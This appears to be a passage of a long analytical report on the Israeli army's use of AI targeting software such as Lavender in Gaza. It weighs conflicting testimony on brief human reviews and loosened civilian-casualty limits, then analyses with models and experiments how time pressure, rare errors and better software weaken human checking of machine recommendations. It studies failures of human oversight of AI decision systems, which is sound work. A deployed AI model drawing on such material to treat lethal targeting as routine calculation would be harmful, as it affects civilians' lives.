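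The accounts conflict on what the rules were. The officers who spoke to Abraham said the army had authorised them to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence. The army told +972 Magazine that an independent examination of the evidence against a target is required "in any case". Listening for a man's voice does not meet that requirement. Either the army gave the authorisation and its answer was wrong for the weeks in question, or the officers mistook their own units' habits for official policy.

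In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a system that did roughly this. He said it had helped find commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021, and that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, according to +972 Magazine, which obtained a recording. However, he supported the army on another point, stressing that people made the decisions in the end.

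The third conflict is over whether officers assessed each strike individually. Two officers told Abraham that a fixed number of civilian deaths was permitted for every suspected junior fighter. One put the number at 15 and the other at 20. One of them said that in practice nobody weighed the harm against the value of the target. The IDF answered that it does not make these assessments by category. A fixed ceiling does not rule out individual assessment, if officers still weigh each strike that falls below it.

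The testimony is stronger because it includes a man who approved of the practice. He describes the same short check as the critics and disagrees with them only about whether it was justified. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* reports that the New York Times, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, also found that the army struck targets on less intelligence than in previous conflicts. Review therefore probably became shorter for some targets in the first weeks. The number of targets affected is unknown, and Noah Sylvia of RUSI points out that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems.

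The documentary *NAZA*, produced by The Guardian and premiered in Venice in September 2026, draws on accounts from 24 anonymous members of the Israeli army and intelligence services, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). Some of the 24 may be people Abraham had already interviewed, since he is one of the film's two directors and it also uses earlier investigative reporting. Overton's *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel’s bombing of Gaza* (2026) separates the new material from what was already public.

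Writing for the advocacy group HonestReporting, O'Donoghue (2026) accuses the film of misleading editing in *The Real “NAZA”*. Two of the main complaints are that the film trimmed remarks by President Isaac Herzog and claimed without support that Israeli intelligence made cases at the International Criminal Court disappear. These complaints bear on the film-makers' credibility, but they do not concern how long analysts spent on a target. The army updated its statement in October, about five weeks after the premiere, and has not withdrawn its denial.

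The Washington Post reports that South Africa's genocide case against Israel in The Hague raises the question of whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb. This is one party's allegation, and no court or official inquiry is known to have published records of how long reviewers took to check targets.

### Other changes that raised the death toll

The army changed several other rules in the same weeks, and these changes would have increased civilian deaths even if analysts had reviewed every target for an hour. The most important change raised the number of civilians an officer could put at risk. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, the New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024), reports that at 1 pm on 7 October the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 people in each strike. Previously, officers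 could risk up to five civilians, and on rare occasions ten, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the investigation. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told The Washington Post that the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level target.

These accounts differ on the old limit but agree that the new one was much higher. According to Country News, the army acknowledges changing its rules of engagement but maintains that its methods stayed within the law. A senior officer told The New York Times that the leadership believed Israel's existence was under threat.

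According to GDN Online, the same order let the army strike ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, where previously it had to wait until they were alone outside. This raises the number of deaths per strike even when the army identifies the target correctly. Bombing family homes was not entirely new. +972 Magazine reports that in the 2014 war, six years before Lavender existed, 606 of the dead belonged to families whose homes the army had bombed, about a quarter of all civilian deaths in that war.

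By B.'s account, his unit could at first risk killing 15 civilians for each junior fighter it targeted. After a week the limit fell to five, which he said made attacks very difficult because the unit could no longer strike a man who was at home with his whole family. Then the limit went up again. Nothing in his account suggests that identity checks became longer while the limit was five. The number of strikes his unit could carry out depended on the limit, however good the review was.

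The army also reportedly cut back on evacuating buildings before strikes, a step separate from identifying fighters. On 11 October it said it had struck 2,687 targets, including 1,329 it classed as "power targets", such as high-rise blocks and public buildings. In earlier operations it had emptied such buildings first, which took two or three hours of phone calls, warning shots and drone surveillance. This time, residents told +972 Magazine, some towers fell without warning. The air force's chief of staff confirmed that it no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". The army pointed to more than 25,000 phone conversations and millions of messages warning people to leave.

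Three officers told +972 Magazine that the army used only unguided bombs against junior fighters, to save more expensive bombs, and that the unguided bombs could bring down a whole house. The IDF replied that a clear majority of its munitions were guided and that its aircraft calculate precise release points for the rest. An American intelligence estimate from December 2023 put the unguided share at about 45 per cent. The officers' account and the IDF's reply can both be true, since the officers were describing only strikes on junior fighters. Hamas also added to the danger by operating from tunnels and positions among civilians, as the army says and several of the officers agreed.

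The timing also makes a single explanation unlikely. By the 14th day of the war, about 3,000 of the people known to have died were women, children or elderly men. If the officers' dates are right, the army had only just begun to adopt Lavender's lists without further checks, so the 20-second check could not have contributed to those deaths. The loss of the second source could have, because the army had dropped it at the outset.

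An invented case shows how much the number of lives saved by identity checks depends on assumptions. An army bombs 1,000 homes, each containing a man on its target list and five civilians, and everyone dies. In 100 of the homes, the listed man is also a civilian. The strikes kill 5,100 civilians (900 × 5 + 100 × 6). A perfect identity check would have prevented the 100 mistaken strikes and saved 600 people, about 12 per cent of the total. The other 4,500 would still have died under the same orders, because the army had identified its targets correctly and decided to bomb them at home.

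But perfect reviews take time, and if the staff could have completed only 500 in the same period, they would have cancelled about 50 strikes. The army would then have bombed 450 homes and killed 2,250 civilians. On that assumption, short reviews account for 2,850 deaths, or 56 per cent. The 100 mistaken strikes caused 600 of those deaths, and the other 2,250 came from strikes on 450 correctly identified men whose files the staff would not have had time to review. Whether 12 or 56 per cent is the better figure depends on how many strikes the army would have carried out with slower reviews, and it might have hired more reviewers or bombed other targets instead.

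The causes also reinforced one another. A fixed limit on civilian deaths permitted more harm and saved time, because staff no longer had to weigh each case, the officers told +972 Magazine. The decision to pursue junior fighters made the target list so long that individual checks seemed too slow. Lavender made that decision practical, because Israel had not routinely tracked junior fighters before the war and didn't know who they were.

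Some of the army's harshest critics put little of the blame on haste. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, argue that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, contends that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The army denies that it meant to kill civilians. If the critics are right, longer reviews under the same orders would have approved many of the same strikes, and a reviewer with an hour for each file would mostly have confirmed that a junior fighter lived in the targeted home with his family.

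## How time pressure changes reliance on a machine's advice

A reviewer who accepts nearly all of a machine's recommendations may trust it too much. But accepting may also be reasonable for a reviewer with only 20 seconds, who can seldom learn enough in that time to outweigh the recommendation. The acceptance rate alone does not distinguish these cases, so it helps to first work out how an unbiased reviewer would behave under the same time limit.

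### A hurried reviewer without bias

Psychologists use sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), to measure how well someone tells true targets from false ones. Suppose each candidate gives the reviewer a weaker or stronger impression that it is real. True targets give stronger impressions on average, but the impressions vary, so some false targets look more convincing than some true ones. Sensitivity is the gap between the average impressions from true and false targets, divided by the standard deviation. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing, and one with a d′ of 2 still gets about 16 per cent of answers wrong if half the candidates are real and both kinds of mistake count equally.

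Let the machine's d′ be 2, and let the reviewer also reach 2 after ten minutes. If the reviewer gathers independent pieces of evidence at a steady rate, d′ grows with the square root of time. If the reviewer's errors are also independent of the machine's, the best possible combination of the two has this sensitivity:

combined d′ = √(machine's d′² + reviewer's d′²)

| Review time | Reviewer's d′ | Combined d′ | Wrong answers after combining | Machine's false nominations that the reviewer should reject |
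|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.00 | 2.83 | 7.9 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 3 minutes | 1.10 | 2.28 | 12.7 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 1 minute | 0.63 | 2.10 | 14.7 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 20 seconds | 0.37 | 2.03 | 15.5 per cent | Almost none |

The machine alone is wrong 15.9 per cent of the time. Ten minutes of review prevents about 80 mistakes per 1,000 candidates, while 20 seconds prevents about four. The last column assumes that the machine gives only a yes or a no. After a yes, a candidate is 84 per cent likely to be real, so the reviewer needs contrary evidence strong enough to overcome odds of more than five to one, which a 20-second look almost never provides. A rational reviewer with only 20 seconds would therefore approve nearly every nomination, including nearly all the false ones.

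These numbers are illustrative, and real reviews need not follow the square-root rule. A reviewer may learn faster than the rule implies by opening the most revealing document first, or may learn nothing in the first minute because it is spent finding the file. A quick look can also catch a mistake that is obvious to a person. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of software that flags someone as a threat when anyone watching the video can see that the person is unarmed.

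The model overstates the benefit of review because it assumes that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. A reviewer who studies only the images and phone records that the software has already processed will tend to make the same mistakes as the software. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, ten minutes of review raises the combined d′ to 2.31 instead of 2.83. If the reviewer reads the data exactly as the machine does, d′ stays at 2 however long the review lasts. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites earlier findings from face recognition that a formula combining independent human and machine judgments can be more accurate than either alone.

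Quick approval of a strike depends on trust in the machine and on a judgment about how much worse a mistaken strike is than a missed target. Wood and colleagues point to a philosophical defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions, and the model describes one such condition, in which the machine knows more than the hurried person. But if a candidate is 84 per cent likely to be a real target, and a mistaken strike is more than about five times as bad as a missed target, a rational reviewer with nothing to add to the machine's assessment should reject the candidate or ask for more time.

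### Where automation bias begins

Deference becomes automation bias when a person gives the machine's advice more weight than the evidence justifies. An unbiased analyst would act on a report that contradicted a high score, rely more on an accurate system than on an inaccurate one, and start checking again once there was time.

Psychologists have proposed several ways haste could turn reasonable deference into bias. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) expect advice to act as an anchor, meaning that people start from the first answer they see and make an effort to move away from it, but stop sooner when hurried. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) suggests that a demanding task leaves people less attention for deciding whether to rely on the machine, so they decide by intuition.

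Experiments often measure overreliance by counting how often people follow wrong advice. The unbiased reviewer in the model also follows wrong advice, and does so more often when hurried, so a higher count does not prove bias. A stricter test is whether people who already had the right answer gave it up for the machine's wrong one.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this test with 28 trained pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. In each round, they had a time limit on half the images. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but they gave up correct estimates for wrong ones at a rate of about 7 per cent, similar to the 6 to 11 per cent reported in other medical fields. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more frequent,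 but the resulting errors were larger and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

Even this test does not fully isolate bias, because someone who sensibly listens to a good adviser will occasionally give up a right answer. A companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports average reliance on the AI of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it fully). Its 560 assisted estimates match 28 experts each judging 20 images, so it probably reports the same experiment and is not a second confirmation.

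### Experiments in which hurried people relied on the machine more

Swaroop and colleagues asked members of the public to play doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and the player had to choose one of five medicines. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 per cent of the time and a wrong one otherwise. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's average score was 0.70. Some players saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle but faced no penalty for running over.

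In the main experiment, 316 people played for 20 minutes, each either with the timer or without it throughout.

| When the AI gave advice | Score without timer | Score with timer | Wrong or inferior advice followed without timer | Wrong or inferior advice followed with timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.66 | 0.51 | | |
| At the start of each puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41 per cent | 59 per cent |
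| After the player's first answer | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36 per cent | 44 per cent |

The timer cut the average time per puzzle from 76 to 41 seconds for players who saw the advice at the start. With the timer, these players followed bad advice much more often, yet their scores barely fell. They still did better than the AI alone and far better than hurried players without advice. Average scores would therefore show little harm from the timer, even though players caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. Catching those mistakes is the main reason for having a human reviewer.

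Some of this extra agreement was reasonable, because a player short of time might knowingly settle for an acceptable medicine. Players also differed consistently in how much they relied on bad advice, and the half who relied on it less outscored the AI even with the timer running.

An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, gave a weaker result. Players alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. When the advice came first, they followed 51 per cent of bad advice without the timer and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could be chance. Players who started without the timer worked differently once they had experienced it, and they stayed fast after it was removed. They may have got into the habit of checking less, or become better at the puzzles. If it was a habit, a targeting team could keep checking less after a wartime rush had passed, but nobody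 has tested that.

More reliance can also improve results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Hurried participants depended on the aid more, which raised overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and lowered it when the aid was unreliable.

Stephen Rice and David Keller reported a similar result in another 2009 study, summarised in Tunstall and Rice's *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013). People with plenty of time to think tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. People under time pressure followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy to see, as one would expect if people need the aid less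 for those targets.

Hua and colleagues found a similar mixture in 2025. Their 129 participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and the photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and could then change their own. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. They changed their answers in 17.7 per cent of trials after a two-second look and 14.8 per cent after a ten-second look. The system improved their accuracy most after the two-second look.

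Participants switched more under time pressure partly because their hurried first answers were wrong more often, and so conflicted more often with a good system. They also switched more when they were unsure. When the system was wrong, they adopted its answer in 33 per cent of the trials in which their first answer was a guess, but in only 7 per cent of those in which they had felt certain. Both patterns are compatible with reasonable deference to the system.

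But the participants' final accuracy was about 79 per cent, much lower than if they had accepted every verdict. They overruled the system when it was right and still missed many of its mistakes. When the system was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44 per cent after a two-second look and by 31 per cent after a ten-second look. The system made only two mistakes at each viewing time, too few to show that haste caused the difference.

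### Experiments in which they did not

Time pressure has sometimes made people worse at airport screening without making them rely more on the machine. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had 45 beginners look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, with five or ten seconds for each. Participants moved a small window across each image, which let the researchers record how much of the bag they inspected. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time indicated in advance whether the bag was dangerous.

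The hurried group detected weapons less reliably and inspected less of the harmless bags, but it did not rely on the aid more than the others did. Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments had set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to rely on the aid. Their own participants also had good reason not to rely on it, because they were more accurate without it.

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a later luggage study by Rieger and Manzey (2022), which set time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. When the advice came before the inspection, time pressure lowered performance with or without the aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure lowered performance only for people without the aid. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and most combinations of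 person and machine did worse than the machine alone.

Time pressure can also make people less likely to follow advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of shortening the study time varied by task. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision. They tended to keep their first answers, perhaps because changing an answer takes time and effort.

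Some of these conflicts arise from whether people answer before or after seeing the machine's answer. People who commit to an answer first and then have only a moment to reconsider tend to keep it, whereas time pressure is more likely to push people towards the machine's answer if they see that first. Order does not explain everything, since Hua's participants answered first and still switched more after a shorter look, though they had no deadline for the second answer. In targeting, analysts usually open a file because the software has nominated someone, so they see the machine's answer first and Swaroop's advice-first condition is the closer comparison. A command could change this by mixing nominated and ordinary files and hiding the machine's verdict until the analyst had recorded a judgment, but analysts would then spend time on ordinary files.

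Research on people supervising drones adds to the disagreement. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, had participants accept or reject an automated system's choice of vehicle for each mission. Participants used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25, and more accurately when the system showed more of its reasoning.

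In *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017) asked 24 students to check the red boxes that target-recognition software had placed on images. When the software was right 80 per cent of the time, students averaged 86 per cent accuracy with a five-second limit and 78 per cent with a ten-second limit. When it was right only 40 per cent of the time, they averaged 85 per cent with five seconds and 86 per cent with ten. These results are poor evidence that haste improves accuracy, because scores varied widely and students took less than three seconds on average under either limit, so the deadlines hardly constrained them.

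### Evidence from military tasks

Military experiments are fewer, and they seldom combine time pressure with wrong advice about a target. In a 2009 study, *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues tested whether hurried people rely more on automation to cope with the added work. They had participants act as strike planners, matching missiles to missions, and changed the timing requirements towards the end. The study bears only indirectly on target review, because using software to match missiles to missions is different from accepting its identification of a house as a fighter's.

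Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The participants played drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. In some scenarios an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong. In others, attacking would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allied troops.

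Participants attacked 96 per cent of the time when an attack was clearly right, 2 per cent when it was clearly wrong and 60 per cent in the dilemmas. Neither time pressure nor the AI had a reported effect on these rates, but both made participants feel less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating of their own responsibility fell from 75 to 69 with the AI and from 73 to 71 when time was short. The results do not show how often participants accepted wrong advice, so they do not measure automation bias. They also come from a small group who knew that nobody would die.

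Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment in 2022, before chatbots became common, surveying 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a suggestion from an "AI" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. People switched more often when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested. Automation bias was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and less common among those who knew more.

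The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier trials, participants could check the answer themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

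Neither study reports a separate effect for time pressure. The difficulty of a trial depended on both the time limit, which was ten or seven seconds, and how much of the aircraft participants could see.

The cadets' advantage is encouraging because in some ways they behaved as an unbiased reviewer would. They switched almost twice as often when told the adviser was well tested, while the comparison group made hardly any distinction. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the comparison group's 52 per cent, and more skilled people have less reason to defer. Practice scores do not explain the whole gap, since the adjusted estimates account for them. Training may explain some of it, but the experiment did not test that.

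Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 per cent of the easier trials. This is some evidence against the fear that officers will obey every machine. But the participants were students answering a short survey, and they had formed their own view before seeing the advice. They had no commander waiting for the next target and no extra work to do if they disagreed with the machine.

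### When rejecting costs more than accepting

When a commander visibly wants more targets, the reviewer has more to consider than whether a target nomination is correct. Accepting the nomination may take one click, while rejecting it may require a written reason and a conversation with a superior.

In an invented example, a reviewer has an eight-hour shift to check 160 candidate targets, or three minutes for each, and every rejection takes ten extra minutes to justify. Rejecting 30 candidates uses 300 minutes, which leaves 68 seconds to review each of the 160. Rejecting only five leaves 161 seconds for each. Because each rejection reduces the time left for other files, a tired reviewer may look for fewer problems, even with little faith in the machine.

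Reviewers may also tolerate more doubt when rejecting a candidate takes time and argument. Suppose a reviewer gives a wrongful approval a weight of 10, for the guilt or blame it brings, and a missed real target a weight of 1. If rejecting takes no effort, the reviewer should reject any candidate with more than a 9 per cent chance of being false. If the time and argument needed to reject have a weight of 2, the threshold rises to 27 per cent.

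This matters most when time is short. In the earlier model, a candidate that the machine identifies as a target has a 16 per cent chance of being false, which falls between the two thresholds. A 20-second look barely changes that figure, so the downside of rejecting a candidate determines the decision in almost every case.

| Review time | Cost of rejecting | False nominations accepted | True nominations accepted |
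|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0 | 3 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 20 seconds | 2 | 96 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 10 minutes | 0 | 9 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 26 per cent | 91 per cent |

A reviewer with ten minutes has enough evidence to resist some of the pressure, but one with only 20 seconds goes from rejecting nearly everything to accepting nearly everything, even though the machine is no more accurate than before. The exact jump depends on the example's invented figures for the consequences of each answer, but whatever the figures, someone who knows little about a case will decide it mostly by those consequences. Training against automation bias would not prevent this, because the reviewer in the example has no such bias.

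Experiments have tested parts of this argument. Swaroop's timer is the closest to a superior's visible wish for speed, because players hurried and followed more bad advice even though running over carried no penalty. But the timer carried no prospect of promotion or reprimand, and accepting the advice took about as much effort as rejecting it. In Liu's experiment, the software's selection went through if the student did nothing. This default applied to every student, so the experiment did not measure its effect.

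The lower sense of responsibility that Salatino and colleagues measured could make a wrongful approval feel less serious and so weaken the reviewer's restraint. Wood and colleagues warn that decision-support systems may worsen action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over waiting. Kahn and colleagues observe that if a command's procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, mistakes can follow even if the person using it is unbiased. They suggest testing this in experiments with teams.

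The claim that a commander's impatience leads reviewers to approve more false targets is an inference, supported by studies of workload in civilian jobs and by the Israeli officers' accounts of superiors demanding targets. No experiment described here put target reviewers under pressure from a real superior and varied the effort needed to reject a nomination. The inference could be wrong if reviewers regard a wrongful death as so terrible that neither paperwork nor shouting would stop them from rejecting a doubtful target. Some surely do, but they would still need enough time to notice that something was wrong.

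The same reasoning suggests a remedy, which is also untested. A command could require reviewers to write a reason for each approval and let candidate targets lapse if no one reviews them. Rushed reviewers would then tend to reject candidates, and the command would miss more real targets.

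## Why a more accurate system does not by itself restore deliberation

The number of mistakes that get through hurried review depends on more than the software's accuracy. More accurate software leaves reviewers fewer mistakes to catch, but that alone does not make it safe for them to work faster.

Suppose a command reviews 100 candidate targets a day, of which 10 per cent are wrong. Its reviewers have time to catch 60 per cent of the errors, so they stop six and approve four. The command then buys more accurate software. Only 3 per cent of the candidates are now wrong, but there are 1,000 a day, and the hurried reviewers catch 15 per cent of the errors, so they approve 25 or 26 wrong targets a day.

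| | Old software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates a day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong candidates | 10 | 30 |
| Errors caught | 6 | 4.5 |
| Errors approved (the error count) | 4 | 25.5 |
| Targets approved | 94 | 995.5 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong (the error rate) | 4.3 per cent | 2.6 per cent |

The error rate falls by about 40 per cent, but the number of errors rises sixfold. An official can therefore correctly call the new system more accurate even though it leads to more wrongful approvals.

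The example assumes that reviewers never reject a real target, and its catch rates are invented but plausible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted mistakes.

### When the error count falls

With N candidates, a share e of them wrong and a share c of the errors caught, the number of errors approved is

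N × e × (1 − c)

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same formula, N × e × (1 − c), to patent offices, courts and scientific journals that receive AI-written submissions. The number of missed errors falls only if this product falls, so a lower error rate (e) has to outweigh any growth in the number of cases (N) and any drop in the share of errors that reviewers catch (c). In the example, N grows tenfold, e falls to 0.3 of its old value, and the share of errors missed rises from 0.4 to 0.85, a factor of 2.125. The number of missed errors is then about 6.4 times what it was (10 × 0.3 × 2.125).

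If the reviewers had still caught 60 per cent of the errors, 12 would have got through. The extra candidates therefore account for the rise from 4 to 12, and the hurried review for the rise from 12 to 25.5. To get back to four errors a day, the command could limit itself to 156 candidates, give reviewers enough time to catch 87 per cent of the errors, or wait for software that is wrong less than 0.47 per cent of the time.

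With an error rate of 0.4 per cent, only four of the 1,000 candidates would be wrong even if nobody reviewed them. A sufficiently accurate system can therefore reduce errors enough to make review unnecessary, but reviewers deliberate no more than before.

Naito is concerned with institutions that can't control how much they receive, such as patent offices, where anyone may file an application. A command has more control because it can limit N by raising the cut-off score.

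The command may not notice that the count has risen. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect (N × e × c). In the example, detected errors fall from six a day to fewer than five, and the share of candidates that reviewers reject falls from 6 per cent to 0.45 per cent. Anyone judging the software by its rejection rate would think it had become 13 times as accurate, when it is only about three times as accurate.

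### Trust built on a good record

Reviewers check less when a machine has usually been right. One Israeli officer said that his unit dropped its extra checks on the names Lavender produced for this reason. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model of checking to show that checking less can be a sensible use of time even with no queue and no impatient commander.

In the model, a worker looks for a mistake in a machine's draft. Each minute of looking has a cost, and so does each mistake that gets through. If κ is the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there, q is the machine's error rate, and q† is the error rate below which checking is not worth the time, the best checking time is

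κ × ln(q ÷ q†)

As long as the machine's error rate q is above q†, a worker who follows this rule lets mistakes through at the rate q†. More accurate software therefore shortens the checking without reducing the rate of mistakes that get through. Once q falls below q†, the worker stops checking.

The reviewers in the example caught 60 per cent of the errors when 10 per cent of candidates were wrong, so the errors they missed amounted to 4 per cent of all candidates. If they chose that amount of checking by Lijo's rule, their q† was 4 per cent. The better software is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, so the same reviewers would stop checking, and all 30 errors a day would get through.

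Reviewers who regard a wrongful strike as far worse would keep checking. Suppose their q† is 0.1 per cent and they need five minutes on average to find a mistake. They would spend 23 minutes on each candidate with the old software and 17 with the new. In both cases, one candidate in 1,000 would be an undetected error, which means one every ten days at the old volume and one a day at the new. Review work would also grow from 38 to 283 staff-hours a day, so the command would need about seven times as many reviewers to avoid hurrying them.

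The rule works only if reviewers know how often the machine is wrong. Renic and Schwarz, in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, argue that operators of targeting software are unlikely to know its success rate, how the benchmark for that rate was set, or how frequent updates affect it. They may then rely on an impression, which a low rejection rate makes too favourable. Lijo tested the effect of overconfidence on AI reviewers that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafting model made only a tenth of its actual errors, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment did not test people, who may be more or less cautious.

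A good record also makes careful work harder to reward. With the old software, a reviewer in the example who approved everything unread would have been right 90 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for one who caught 60 per cent of the errors. With the new software, the figures would be 97 and 98.8 per cent, so a supervisor would see much less difference between the two. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay depends only on measured accuracy, the pay needed to keep people making an effort grows without limit as the machine's errors approach zero. Target analysts do not earn a fee per correct answer, and many would take care without a reward. But their superiors also judge them by results, and could learn little from those results about who had read the files.

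### Saved time spent on more targets

Software that halves the work on each candidate target lets a command study each one for longer or process more of them. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited capacity who faces this choice. As the AI improves, the worker's best response is to put less effort into each project and complete more projects. Total performance rises if the worker judges the AI correctly, but if the worker overrates it, effort can fall so far that a better AI lowers total performance over a certain range.

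Even the favourable result would be less welcome in targeting, because Qi and Wang measure total output. A failed project adds nothing to that total, but a strike on a wrong target may kill people by mistake.

The few public figures suggest that American analysts have used at least some of the time saved by software to review more images. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts went through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with the help of Maven's computer vision. If their working hours did not change, they spent about 29 per cent less time on each image. That need not mean worse analysis, since the software may have taken over the dull first look, but it does mean that the analysts did not keep all the saved time for harder questions.

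### Errors too rare to find

People searching for something rare often miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the object people were looking for was present. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misses rose from 7 per cent when half the displays contained the object to 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. For a target reviewer, the rare object is evidence of a mistake, such as a sign that a suspected barracks is now a clinic.

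Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect on specialists doing their real work. Over nine months they slipped 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal caseload of 14 radiologists, where about 1 in 300 patients had cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

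The main cause seems to be a change in expectations. When targets are rare, searchers are less willing to report something doubtful, and they give up sooner. Evans and colleagues note that this is usually sensible, since a light in the sky is probably not a flying saucer. Lapses of attention also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches in which 10 per cent or 50 per cent of displays contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

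The effect can become much stronger as errors get rarer. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Software accurate enough to bring the example's error count back to four would leave reviewers looking for mistakes nearly as rare as the items in the second group.

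Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that searchers missed far fewer rare targets when they could go back and correct an answer. This suggests that many of the misses came from responding too fast. A command could do the same by letting reviewers withdraw an approval until shortly before the strike.

Other remedies have worked less well. Wolfe's team later tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also produced more false alarms. Adding reviewers may not help either, because a majority vote will miss any item that most of them miss. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which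 pooling more people's judgments increased misses when 10 per cent of the images were positive.

Nobody has published a test of the effect on target reviewers. It probably applies better to searching images for signs of civilian life than to comparing documents. The example's fall from 10 to 3 per cent covers only part of the range in these experiments, so rarity alone would probably not cut the catch rate from 60 to 15 per cent.

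### What the published accuracy figures measure

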